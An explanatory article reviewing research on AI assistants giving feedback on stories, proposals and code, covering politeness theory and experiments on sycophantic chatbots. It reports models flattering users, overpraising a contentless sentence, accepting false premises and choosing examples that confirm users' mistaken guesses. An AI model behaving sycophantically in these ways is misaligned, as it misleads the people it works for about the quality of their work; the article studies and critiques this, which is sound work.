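# How AI assistants should criticise creative and professional work across cultures

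## What useful criticism requires and how assistants fall short

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large body of human writing. Some users paste in a short story, a proposal, some code or an essay and ask what is wrong with it. Assistants often answer sensibly, but they also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, flattering them or validating them beyond what the facts support. Even accurate criticism can fail, because phrasing that one reader finds clear and respectful can seem rude to another, or so mild that they don't notice the criticism.

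### What feedback is for

Much of the research on feedback comes from education. In *The Power of Feedback*, Hattie and Timperley (2007) define feedback broadly as information, from a source such as a teacher or a book, about some aspect of a person's performance or understanding. They argue that its main purpose is to reduce the gap between current performance and a goal, and that to do so it must answer three questions: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next?

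One invented example is a 2,000-word short story that its author will send to a magazine next week. The dialogue is strong, but the opening is slow because it is all backstory, and the ending depends on a coincidence. A second invented example is a two-page funding proposal. Its aim is clear, but its budget items add up to 46,000 and its stated total is 40,000.

The purpose of each piece determines what counts as a fault and how much it matters. A 6,000 discrepancy is a slip in someone's private notes, but in a proposal it gives the funder a reason to doubt the rest of the budget. The story's backstory might do no harm in the first chapter of a long novel, whereas in 2,000 words it takes up space the story needs.

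The verdict is the assistant's judgement of how good the work is for its purpose and what its main strengths and faults are. The wording is how the assistant expresses that verdict, including the order of the points, the tone, the directness and any softening. An assistant could tell the proposal's author, "The total is wrong. The items come to 46,000, not 40,000." It could also write, "It may be worth checking the total, since I make the items 46,000 rather than 40,000." Both give the same verdict. "The budget might benefit from another look" does not, because the author could read it and never find the error. As a rough test, two wordings give the same verdict if the author would come away from either with the same list of faults and the same sense of how serious they are.

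The verdict should depend only on the work and its purpose, but the wording can reasonably change with the reader, and there is some evidence that wording affects whether feedback helps. Hattie and Timperley report a meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi of 131 studies comparing people who received feedback with people who did not. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.38 standard deviations, but about a third of the effects were negative. The average gain was 0.47 when the feedback posed little threat to self-esteem and 0.08 when it posed a lot. This comparison is between different studies, so something else about them may explain part of the difference.

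Replacing criticism with compliments seems unlikely to help, though. In the same meta-analysis, feedback that included praise for the task had an average effect of 0.09, against 0.34 for feedback without it. Hattie and Timperley find this unsurprising because praise contains so little information about how to do the task.

### Praise, agreement and validation

Agreement, emotional validation and praise are easy to confuse. Suppose the story's author writes, "I think the opening drags, and I'm nervous about sending this out." An assistant that answers "Yes, the opening drags" is agreeing with the user. If it says "It's natural to be nervous before a submission", it is offering emotional validation, which acknowledges a feeling without judging the story. If it says "The dialogue is sharp", it is praising the work. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) define praise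 from an AI as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products, and they distinguish it from agreement and validation. All three remarks here are fair, and none is sycophantic.

An assistant can disagree with a user and overpraise them in the same reply. If an author calls the ending the best part of their story, the assistant might reply that the ending depends on a coincidence, but that only a writer of rare gifts would have attempted it. The disagreement is sound, but the compliment is unfounded. Disagreement can also be a form of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who confesses that they may have done something wrong and a model that replies that they did nothing wrong. The model contradicts the user but tells them what they probably hoped to hear, so a test that looked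 only for agreement would miss the flattery.

Praise becomes excessive, on the definition that Vennemeyer and colleagues use, when it goes beyond what the situation warrants. They work this out by subtraction:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted (or zero, if the result is negative)

Better work warrants more praise, but the same work warrants less when it comes from someone we would expect to be more able. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but sounds odd when said to an engineer. An assistant can vary its praise in this way and still follow the rule that the verdict depends only on the work, as long as it keeps praise and verdict separate. It would call the sum correct in both cases, but praise the child more.

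In one of their examples, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", with a teacher as the supposed user. The sentence is grammatical but has almost no content. The model replied that it had "a poetic, contemplative quality" and that the tension between "jumble" and "balance" was "genuinely interesting". Gentler or blunter phrasing would not have fixed this reply, because it attributed depth to a sentence that had none. The reply was not a case of agreement either, since the sentence hardly makes a claim that anyone could agree with.

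Vennemeyer and colleagues found excess praise in 12 to 32 per cent of replies, depending on the model, and much more of it in moral reasoning and judgements of profundity than in mathematics or chemistry. If that pattern carries over to manuscripts, assistants are more likely to overpraise a story than a budget, because no calculation can show that an ending is weak in the way that adding up the items can show that a total is wrong.

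### Face and the softening of criticism

People often soften their criticism of one another. The most influential explanation is the theory of politeness that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in 1978 and again in 1987. It uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, explains that Brown and Levinson divide face into positive face, the wish for other people's approval, and negative face, the wish to act without their interference.

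Criticism can threaten both. To tell the author that the ending fails is to disapprove of something the author made, which threatens positive face. To add that the author should rewrite it puts pressure on what the author does next, which threatens negative face. Brown and Levinson call such remarks face-threatening acts, and they rank a speaker's options by how much threat each one carries. For the story's ending, from the most threatening option to the least, the options might sound like this:

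| Strategy | What an assistant might write |
|---|---|
| State it baldly | "The ending rests on a coincidence. Rewrite it." |
| State it with positive politeness, which affirms the hearer | "Your characters talk so well that I wanted them to bring about the ending themselves, instead of a coincidence doing it." |
| State it with negative politeness, which avoids imposing | "You may see this differently, but the ending seems to me to rest on a coincidence." |
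| Hint at it, or go "off record" | "Magazine editors see a lot of coincidences." |
| Leave it out | "The dialogue is sharp." |

According to the theory, speakers choose among these by adding up the social distance between the two people, their relative power, and how much the act imposes on the hearer. The larger the sum, the more softening they use. Brown and Levinson also allow plain speech when it serves the hearer's interest, as when somebody tells a driver they have left the headlights on. A user who asks what is wrong with a proposal is in a similar situation.

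The ranking measures threat to face, not how much the author learns. A bald statement and a polite one both tell the author about the coincidence, but a hint may not. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a teaching text, describes an off-record act as ambiguous enough that nobody can hold the speaker to a particular intent. That ambiguity is useful in social conversation but not much use to a writer with a week left to revise. Silence ranks as the safest choice, but if the critic says nothing, the story goes to the magazine with the coincidence in place.

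Some researchers treat politeness as a trade-off. In a model that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020, a speaker choosing a remark weighs three aims: to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as a certain kind of speaker, for instance as both honest and kind. A speaker who gives more weight to the listener's feelings might say "it wasn't terrible" instead of "it was bad". *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies this model to AI. The model is a plausible description of how people talk, but following it when giving criticism is a problem because it lets the speaker sacrifice information for kindness. An assistant can avoid this by separating the verdict from the wording. It first decides what the author needs to learn, then chooses the kindest phrasing that conveys it.

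*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses scenarios from Yoon and colleagues to test whether language models balance being informative and being kind as people do. In each scenario, one character comments on another's performance, such as a piano piece, whose true quality is rated from zero to three hearts. The speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both, and picks from eight remarks ranging from "was terrible" to "was amazing", including negated ones such as "wasn't good". When the performance was poor and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, people and the best-fitting open model preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". When the only aim was to inform, people often chose "was bad", but the models sometimes still softened their remarks.

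Zhao and Hawkins also let people and models write their own remarks. Human judges preferred the models' versions in 66 per cent of comparisons, but the models relied on negative politeness, which means hedging and distancing, even where people would have built rapport. An author who reads "I'm somewhat concerned that this might not be optimal" may find it cold as well as vague.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, either by affirming a self-image that should be challenged or by withholding a correction the user needs. They put 3,027 personal questions to eight models and compared the replies with human ones. The models gave emotional validation in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for people, and used indirect language in 87 per cent, compared with 20 per cent. They accepted the user's framing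 in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for people.

Not all of this is dishonesty. The *Social Sycophancy* paper notes that validation and indirect language are matters of expression, and it cites research in which people were more likely to take advice when it was polite. But accepting a false premise is a matter of substance. An assistant that hedges its remark about the budget may still have found the 6,000, while one that accepts 40,000 as the total and discusses how to spend it has failed at the task, however it phrases the discussion.

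Brown and Levinson's claim that face wants operate in all cultures is the most disputed part of their theory. Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews critics, many of them working on Japanese and Chinese, who object that the theory treats politeness as a strategy that individuals choose. These critics argue that much of Japanese politeness consists of recognising each person's social position, and that the grammar can make this compulsory. Even "Today is Saturday" requires a verb form that marks the relationship between speaker and listener. Other scholars answer that all languages mix choice and convention, in different proportions. The table of strategies is therefore best used to describe softened criticism. It can't be used to predict which version a given reader will find polite, and cultures differ in how much directness they expect.

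### Why models learn to flatter

The way developers train assistants partly explains why they fall short. A model first learns from a huge quantity of text and then from examples of particular tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes preference tuning as the stage that follows. Human raters, or a model that imitates them, score alternative answers, and the training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. This method rewards whatever raters like, which includes clear and accurate answers and may also include compliments.

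There is evidence that both users and training data reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, and those with the sycophantic one rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. The *Social Sycophancy* paper examined datasets that developers use for preference training and found that they also reward face-saving behaviour. Both papers concern personal advice, so applying their findings to stories and budgets is an inference, but it seems fairly safe, since an author who has just shared a draft has at least as much reason to enjoy a compliment. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that adding "What do you think?" to a user's text, which is more or less what an author asks, raised the rate of excess praise in all four models they tested.

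### The order of the task

An assistant that receives the story or the proposal has to judge the work, select which points to report, word them for this reader, and respond if the author disputes them. Judging has to come first because an assistant that starts out intending to encourage can easily judge the work too kindly and call the story's coincidence a bold choice. Selection comes before wording because the story's author has only a week, and a complete list of small flaws could distract from the problem with the ending. Disputes come last, and the assistant can properly reconsider its judgement if the author offers new information about the work. If the proposal's author explains that a partner has already paid 6,000 of the costs, the assistant should revise its judgement and suggest that the proposal state this. If the author replies only that the budget took three days to prepare,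 the judgement should stand because the items still add up to 46,000.

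## What flattering AI feedback does to people's work

A writer who is flattered about a story might enjoy the praise, think better of the story and revise it less, yet the finished version might be no worse. Researchers have therefore measured different outcomes: the quality of the finished work, how much authors revise it, what they believe about it and how much they like the assistant. The evidence that people like agreeable assistants is fairly strong, but the evidence about the quality of the work is patchy and depends a great deal on the task.

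### Emails and cover letters

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied something close to an ordinary request for feedback. They had 198 US residents write two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and the other asking a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, then asked a chatbot for feedback at least twice. They made all the revisions themselves because the chatbot had instructions not to rewrite the email.

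All the writers used GPT-5.4-mini, but Naveed and Fain gave it one of four personas through its system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded every draft from 0 to 5 using the scoring guide of an English-language test. It graded without information about which persona the writer had used or whether the draft was a first or final one.

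| Persona | Its instructions | Average gain | Adjusted final score, compared with baseline | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Put accuracy first and skip unnecessary praise | 0.337 | +0.027 | 14.65 |
| Baseline | None beyond the task | 0.285 | – | 8.88 |
| Soft-sycophantic | Affirm first, then raise concerns gently | 0.316 | +0.042 | 6.69 |
| Hard-sycophantic | Agree, and never say that the user is wrong | 0.239 | +0.036 | 8.78 |

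All four groups improved, by 0.296 points on average. The grader scored in half-point steps, so this is equivalent to about three in five emails gaining half a point and the rest staying the same. Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in final scores between personas after adjusting for the quality of the first draft and for which email it was.

This null result is weaker than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the objective persona and the baseline, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from −0.126 to 0.179. At the upper end, objective feedback would add three-fifths of the average participant's gain, and at the lower end it would subtract two-fifths. The experiment makes a large difference unlikely for emails of this kind, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that a writer would still care about.

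The set-up also made any difference hard to find. About 64 per cent of the participants rated their written English as advanced, so many first drafts probably had little room to improve. The baseline persona was fairly sycophantic in separate benchmark tests, which makes it a poor stand-in for neutral feedback. All four personas shared instructions that listed grammar, organisation and missing requirements among the things the chatbot could point out, so even the hard-sycophantic persona may have told people that they had forgotten to ask the shop for a timeline. Nobody revised without feedback, so part of the 0.296 improvement may have come simply from people rereading their own email.

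Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, came closer to separating the effect of the verdict from the effect of the wording. They asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job in social media marketing, and invited them back a few days later to revise it. Everyone received a critique of their letter from GPT-4, which had been instructed to be strict and harsh. For about half, the critique ended with a 50-word summary that presented the same criticisms as opportunities. Separately, the researchers gave each person a random score of either 4 or 2 out of 5 for their letter.

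The score changed the verdict, while the summary mainly changed the wording, because the full critique stayed in place. Sometimes the summary changed more than the wording. In the example Yang and colleagues print, the critique calls the letter "excessively informal" and its main argument weak, but the summary calls the letter "a promising foundation".

Two raters who did not know the purpose of the study rated the revised letters on a scale from 4 to 20. The four groups averaged between 12.87 and 13.45, and neither the summary nor the score made a detectable difference. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3, so with 137 people the study had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of one point. As with the emails, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

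Still, changing the feedback can improve people's revisions. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in a large undergraduate course. Students produced better revisions when their teaching assistant could adopt or edit suggestions from an AI than when the teaching assistant wrote the feedback alone. The paper attributes this partly to the AI's help in covering every item in a detailed marking guide, so the students probably got a fuller list of what was wrong.

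That suggests one explanation for the null results. Everyone in the cover-letter experiment received the same kind of critique, with or without a kind summary, and the shared instructions may have had a similar effect in the email experiment. If so, flattery does little damage to the finished work as long as the author still gets the list of faults. This may not hold when an assistant leaves out faults to please the author, a case neither experiment isolated.

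AI help does not automatically improve work. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares research proposals from teams of people working with AI and from all-human teams, and human experts did not rate the AI-assisted proposals significantly higher. However, the two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

### Tasks with a right answer

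The harm is much easier to see when the user is mistaken about something checkable. For *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. They planted four errors in each of two short programs that trained a model to sort cases into two classes, such as people with high and low incomes, and asked each student to repair both. Students worked for 10 to 15 minutes on one program with a high-sycophancy chatbot and on the other with a low-sycophancy one.

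Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model read each question, inferred what the student had misunderstood, and passed this on to whichever chatbot was answering. The high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to go along with the student's beliefs. The low-sycophancy chatbot did not, and it tended to correct the misunderstanding without being told to.

Bo and colleagues measured success by how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

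relative improvement = (student's score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The score is F1, a standard measure of how well a model identifies the target cases. Students achieved 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 5 per cent with the high-sycophancy one, which Bo and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Results varied widely between students, so the true gap may be much smaller or larger than 44 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

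The students asked mistaken questions about equally often in the two conditions and relied on the chatbots to a similar extent, but the answers they relied on were different. One student put a mistaken idea to the high-sycophancy chatbot, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. But correction did not always work. Another student was sure that a model with only six features could not have a certain fault, and ignored the low-sycophancy chatbot when it said otherwise.

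This experiment is more about agreement than praise. In an illustration by Bo and colleagues, the low-sycophancy chatbot opens with "Great idea" and then corrects the user's misconceptions. A student could get an undeserved compliment from it and still learn what was wrong.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a simpler problem with many more people. They told 557 participants that the three numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds GPT-5.1 gave them a new example. Many people start with a guess that is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". An example like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so they learn nothing from it, whereas 2-8-14 shows that the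 guess is wrong.

Batista and Griffiths varied how the model chose its examples. When it drew them at random from sets that satisfied the rule, 29.5 per cent of participants discovered the rule. The figure was 14.1 per cent when the model picked examples that contradicted the participant's guess and 8.4 per cent when it picked examples that fitted the guess, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. When the model had no instructions about examples, 5.9 per cent of participants discovered the rule, no better than when it picked examples that fitted their guesses.

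More people dropped out of the random condition than out of the others, which may have inflated its success rate. But even if a sixth of that group had left and all of them had missed the rule, the rate would still have been about 25 per cent. Another group used a model told to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, the closest the experiment came to plain flattery. In that group 11.8 per cent found the rule, so there is no sign that enthusiasm lowered people's success more than the unmodified model's choice of examples did.

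The effect of flattering feedback depends largely on the kind of fault. The proposal's budget is like the debugging task, because there is a correct total and the author either learns of the error or doesn't. An assistant that accepted 40,000 would very probably leave the author with a worse proposal than one that corrected it. These experiments support that claim, at least for non-experts in a single short session, but they don't show whether flattery makes people's writing worse in general. The effect on the story is even harder to judge, because we can learn little about fiction from an email to a shop, and Batista and Griffiths themselves remark that in creative work it is often right to go along with what the user has in mind.

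### How much people revise

Plain criticism seems to make people do slightly more work. In the email experiment, people with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, while people with the soft-sycophantic persona added about 7. Naveed and Fain report a significant difference only between these two personas. Persona had no significant effect on a broader measure that counts all the changes between two drafts. The additional words did not make the emails detectably better.

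Yang and colleagues compared the wording of each person's first and final cover letters on a scale where 1 means that the two use the same words in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.81 for people given a score of 2 out of 5 and 0.87 for those given a 4, so the low score led to more revision. Kinder wording, in the form of a positive summary, made no detectable difference. An honest assistant could not use low scores this way to motivate people, because the scores had nothing to do with the letters, but it has some reason to think that it can be kind about a real fault without making the author complacent.

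Harsh feedback also had drawbacks. One participant wrote, "I completely ignored the rudest parts." Another, who received a low score and no summary, felt attacked and changed only a few things.

The largest experiment on revision concerns preprints, the papers that scientists post online before peer review. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a team led by Binglu Wang and Yian Yin randomised 34,340 preprints from the first half of 2024, balancing the groups across 150 fields. For some of the preprints, they used a language model to write structured feedback, which they sent to the authors. They analysed about 31,000 preprints that were still in their first version when the feedback went out.

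*When AI Whispered to Thousands of Papers* (Yanjiang, 2026) reports that authors who received feedback were 12.55 per cent more likely to post a revised version within a month. This is a relative increase. If 10 authors in 100 would have revised anyway, about 11 would after feedback. The effect was strongest among early-career scientists and among authors in regions where English is not the main language of research, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. The comparison group heard nothing, so part of the effect may come from receiving any message about one's paper. The experiment also counted revisions without judging them, so it can't show whether the papers got better.

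### Knowing that the critic is a machine

People may respond differently to criticism because it comes from an AI, regardless of its content. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested this with 148 people, mostly novices, who were taking a tutorial on writing programs that draw pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all the feedback from the same template. One group knew the feedback came from an AI and received it after five seconds. A second group also knew this but waited a minute. Morris and Maes told a third group, which also waited a minute, that a human teaching assistant had written the feedback.

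Of the 50 people in the third group, 23 did not believe this. Those who believed it or were unsure spent an average of 948 seconds on the task, compared with 741 for people who had waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI. The difference did not meet the stricter threshold that Morris and Maes had set because they were testing several outcomes. The comparison is also between part of one randomly assigned group and all of another, and people who were already enjoying the tutorial may have been more willing to believe in the teaching assistant. However, the two parts of the third group were similar on everything Morris and Maes had measured beforehand, including coding experience and opinion of AI.

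The disbelievers wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew from the start they were dealing with an AI, and were more likely to say they had skimmed the feedback. Morris and Maes had not planned this analysis in detail, and the groups are small. If the pattern is real, people may make less effort for an AI that is open about being one than for a human reader, but they make even less when they suspect an AI is posing as a human.

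People who waited a minute for AI feedback wrote more complex programs than those who got it almost at once, perhaps because the pause gave them time to think. But the complexity score counts things like shapes, colours and loops, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better picture.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, looked at what people write when they know an AI will grade it. They paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs and promised a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent. Half the participants expected ChatGPT to judge them and half expected a graduate student. Those writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) and spent slightly less time on each. They also pasted in text about twice as often, which suggests more use of outside tools.

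Both ChatGPT and human graders then scored every caption. ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a human, by 6.32 points to 6.05 out of 9. The human graders slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT, by 5.07 to 4.97. Almog and colleagues conclude that quality falls when people write for an AI, because at equal length, the captions written for ChatGPT scored lower with both kinds of grader. But the choice of judge changed the length, and the human graders tended to reward longer captions. Someone who wants good captions has no obvious reason to adjust for length. Whether the work got worse therefore depends on whether one thinks it is fair to compare only captions of equal length.

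### What people believe about their work

After revising their work, people can have a higher opinion of it than an independent reader would. Yang and colleagues asked participants to rate the effort they had put into their cover letters, the quality of the letters and their confidence in them. On a seven-point scale combining these answers, people who had seen the positive summary averaged 5.62, while the others averaged 5.15. The independent raters saw no such difference between the letters. They may have missed a small improvement, but the simplest reading is that the summary affected people's opinion of their letters more than the quality of the letters.

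Bo and colleagues observed something similar with students' beliefs about a problem. Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program, from certainly false to certainly true. Where they had started out wrong, they moved towards the right answer after using the low-sycophancy chatbot, but showed no reliable change after using the high-sycophancy one.

Batista and Griffiths offer a mathematical account of how this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly well. Let h stand for any possible rule, h* for the user's current guess, d₀ for what the user has seen so far and d₁ for the next example. A rational user updates by Bayes' rule:

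p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

In words, a rule becomes more credible to the extent that it would have made the new example likely. If examples come from the real world, repeated updating leads towards the true rule, provided that the user is considering it at all. A sycophantic assistant instead chooses examples that would be likely if the user's guess were true, so it draws d₁ from p(d | h*). The user doesn't know this and updates as usual. Averaged over all the guesses that users might bring and all the examples they might then receive, the result is

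E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Each user keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and becomes surer of it, but users as a group get no closer to the truth.

An invented case shows both effects. Suppose that many authors are evenly torn over whether readers forgive a coincidence at the end of a story. If readers do, 80 per cent of stories that end this way succeed, and if they don't, 20 per cent do. Half the authors tell an assistant they think readers forgive it, and half say they think readers don't. The assistant gives each author one example, showing a success to 80 per cent of the first group and a failure to 80 per cent of the second. The authors assume the examples were picked at random. Each group ends up, on average, 68 per cent sure of the view it stated, but the average across all the authors is still a 50 per cent chance that readers forgive coincidences. This can happen even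 if every example is a real story, accurately described, because the assistant chose the examples to suit what each author had said.

Results from the number game supported this. Between the first and last rounds, participants' confidence, rated from 0 to 100, rose by 9.5 points when the examples fitted their guesses and by 5.4 with the unmodified model. It fell by 20.6 points when the examples contradicted their guesses and by 56.8 when the examples were random. The group given random examples found the rule most often and also lost the most confidence. A writer who feels less sure of a draft after good criticism may be making progress.

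Flattering feedback can also make people surer that they have behaved well. In the experiments on personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues, participants discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to try to repair the relationship. The sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person less often. It seems plausible that an assistant's praise could likewise keep an author from thinking about the reader, but this extrapolates from personal conflicts to written work.

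### How much people like the assistant

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, both in live conversations and in an experiment where 804 people read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic reply to someone else's conflict. In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

Naveed and Fain report a similar preference in a study separate from their one on revising emails. In it, 200 other people discussed social media moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics with one of the same four personas. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. They rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. These ratings are only indirect evidence about feedback on work,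 because people may react differently to disagreeing with a chatbot about plastics than to hearing that their email is unclear.

Neither of the sycophantic personas scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. This suggests that developers would gain little user satisfaction by making an already agreeable model more agreeable.

Users are also poor at noticing sycophancy that harms them. The students in the study by Bo and colleagues rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, despite the large gap in their results. When interviewed, 17 of the 24 described no difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Some blamed their trouble with the high-sycophancy chatbot on their own badly chosen questions. The students did sense that they had improved the program more with the low-sycophancy chatbot and that it had offered more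 alternative ideas, but they did not credit it with being more helpful.

It is unclear what people dislike about a more candid assistant. The objective persona had instructions to be respectful, but also to push back directly and omit unnecessary praise, so it differed from the others in both content and manner. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell which lowered its ratings. If the manner did, an assistant could regain much of the lost goodwill by rewording its criticism without changing its verdict. If people dislike hearing that they are wrong, careful wording will help less, and an honest assistant will get somewhat lower ratings.

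## Reaching a verdict and keeping to it

An assistant should decide what it thinks of a draft before it starts writing the reply. To do that, it needs to know what the work is for, who will read it and what standard those readers will apply. Users often leave some of this out, so the assistant can ask, or make the most likely assumption and state it, for example "I've read this as a submission to a general fiction magazine." An author who meant something else can then correct the assumption instead of arguing with a verdict without knowing what it was based on.

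Next, the assistant lists the strengths and faults, each with the passage that supports it. It helps to separate what the text contains from what that does to the work. Anyone with the story in front of them can check that a missing letter turns up by chance. Whether this weakens the ending is a judgement, and it depends on the standard. For the two invented works, with a few details filled in, the list might look like this:

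| Work | What the text contains | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Two sisters argue over who will take the dog, and the reader gathers that their mother has died | Main strength: the dialogue conveys grief that nobody mentions |
| Story | Their mother's missing letter turns up in a second-hand coat that one of them happens to buy | Main fault: luck settles the quarrel, not anything the sisters do |
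| Story | The first 450 words recount their childhood before anyone speaks | Lesser fault: nearly a quarter of the story passes before it gets going |
| Proposal | The first paragraph states what the project will do, for whom and by when | Main strength: the aim is clear |
| Proposal | Salaries of 28,000, equipment of 11,000 and travel of 7,000 come to 46,000, but the stated total is 40,000 | Main fault: the funder can't tell how much the project needs |

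The story isn't ready for the magazine, mainly because of the ending, but the dialogue is good enough to make a revision worthwhile. The proposal makes its case clearly, but its author should not send it until the figures add up. The assistant can't tell whether the total or one of the items is wrong, and it should say so in its verdict.

Some models already tie their comments to the text well. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT's reviews of research papers referred to particular sections, tables and equations much more often than human reviews did, although Llama's rarely did. There is also some evidence for judging one quality at a time. When a model scores several qualities of an essay together, its general impression tends to affect every score, which researchers call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that scoring each quality in a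 separate request halved this effect, though only in an exploratory test. An assistant in an ordinary chat gives a single response, so the nearest equivalent is to find the evidence for each point before judging the whole.

### Creative and professional work

A funder sets the limits and eligible costs for a proposal, so a budget of 46,000 fails a 40,000 limit whatever the author intended. The author of a story chooses much of the standard it should be judged by. A slow opening, for example, could ruin a thriller but suit an elegy. The distinction isn't strict, since magazines have word limits and a proposal can be dull without breaking any rule, but the source of the standard affects how far an assistant can trust its own verdict.

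Models do fairly well when there are outside requirements to check. In *BenGER* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini marked solutions to problems in German law, and its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average marks of human reviewers. On whether a solution passed or failed, the agreement was 0.60 on a measure called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

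Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Two editors who each accept half of all submissions would agree on 50 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, kappa is 0.4.

The law results were best on criteria with a clear structure and worst on presentation and form. *LitReview Arena* (2026) describes a similar split in judging literature reviews. A Qwen model's scores correlated moderately with experts' scores (0.55) on whether a review covered the expected papers, but the model struggled to tell good analysis from plausible but wrong statements.

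The choice of model matters too. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority of experts on 78 per cent of items, a kappa of 0.54, while Claude Opus 5 agreed on 65 per cent, a kappa of 0.34. Pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.43. GPT-5.6's higher kappa doesn't show that it is a better judge than the experts, because a majority is a steadier target than one person's opinion, and the comparison left out items on which the experts had no majority.

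Experts agree even less about fiction. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports figures from an earlier study in which experts applied pass-or-fail tests of craft to short stories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.39 for plot structure and for pacing, 0.31 for character and 0.27 for coherence. The invented story's two faults concern structure and pacing, where these experts agreed most, but a competent editor could still easily disagree with the assistant about either. The assistant should therefore be firm about the budget and more tentative about the opening.

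### How well models judge fiction

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared how Llama 3.3, an open model, and human readers rated the same 200 short stories. People had posted 100 of the stories on Reddit, and five AI models had written the other 100. The 115 readers, who included academics and students, rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them.

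Readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity, and Llama gave them 4.90. For value, which covers whether a story is enriching or engaging to read, the averages were 2.90 and 4.65. Llama also ranked the human stories differently than the readers did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31 for elaboration, which is largely about detail, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

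Those correlations partly reflect the study's methods. When nearly every story gets a 5, the scores barely distinguish between them, and with only about two human ratings per story, the readers' averages are also noisy. Most of the readers weren't expert critics, and Llama 3.3 is well behind current models. The inflated scores are harder to explain away. An author would have received a near-perfect score from this model for a story that left readers lukewarm.

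Forcing a choice between two texts avoids the problem of inflated scores. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general-purpose models on 1,800 pairs of model-written pieces in English and Chinese, in genres from fiction to advertising copy. Both pieces in a pair were free of obvious errors and similar in length. Eleven annotators with eight hours' training had scored the pieces, and a pair was included only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same piece and the scores differed by at least a point. On average, the models picked the preferred piece 53.9 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. On the English pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 65.7 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3 48.1 per cent.

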